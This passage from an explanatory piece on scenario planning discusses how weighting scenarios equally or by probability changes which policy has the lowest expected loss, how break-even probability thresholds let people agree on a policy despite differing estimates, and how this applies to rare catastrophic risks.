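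Averaging the results across scenarios makes one extreme case less decisive, but the weight each feared future gets then depends on how many scenarios describe it, as with the US National Planning Scenarios. With one version each of A, B and C, policy 2 has the lowest average loss. If people who worry about A write four versions of it, A gets two-thirds of the weight and policy 1 has the lowest average loss. Mengesha and colleagues still prefer equal weights, because choosing different weights brings back the problem of prediction.

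Planners who weight all scenarios equally also can't adjust for later events. In CFG's Plateau scenario, a lack of investment is stopping companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026. If investment stays strong, planners should take Plateau less seriously, but in an unweighted grid it will count as much as before.

People can often agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. In the original example, with B and C equally likely, someone who thinks A has a 20 per cent chance and someone who thinks it has a 55 per cent chance should both choose policy 2. They need to settle their disagreement only if one of them puts the chance above 60 per cent, where policy 1 becomes better, or below 14 per cent, where policy 3 does. The 60 per cent threshold stays the same however they divide the remaining probability between B and C, because policy 1 loses 30 billion more than policy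 2 in both. The 14 per cent threshold changes with that division, and if C is twice as likely as B, policy 3 never has a lower expected loss than policy 2.

Once analysts who use robust decision making have found the conditions under which a policy fails, they can ask how likely those conditions would have to be for another policy to be better. This is usually easier to answer than how likely the conditions actually are, and it shows which disagreements are worth spending time on.

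For rare catastrophes, the threshold may fall within the range of people's estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's second biological panel, for example, estimates of the risk of a large outbreak often differed by a factor of 200 or more, so the decision on a safeguard may depend on a number that nobody can justify. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid this problem, because a government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is still acting as if the risk were below the threshold. It should at least state that assumption so that people who think the risk is higher can challenge the decision.
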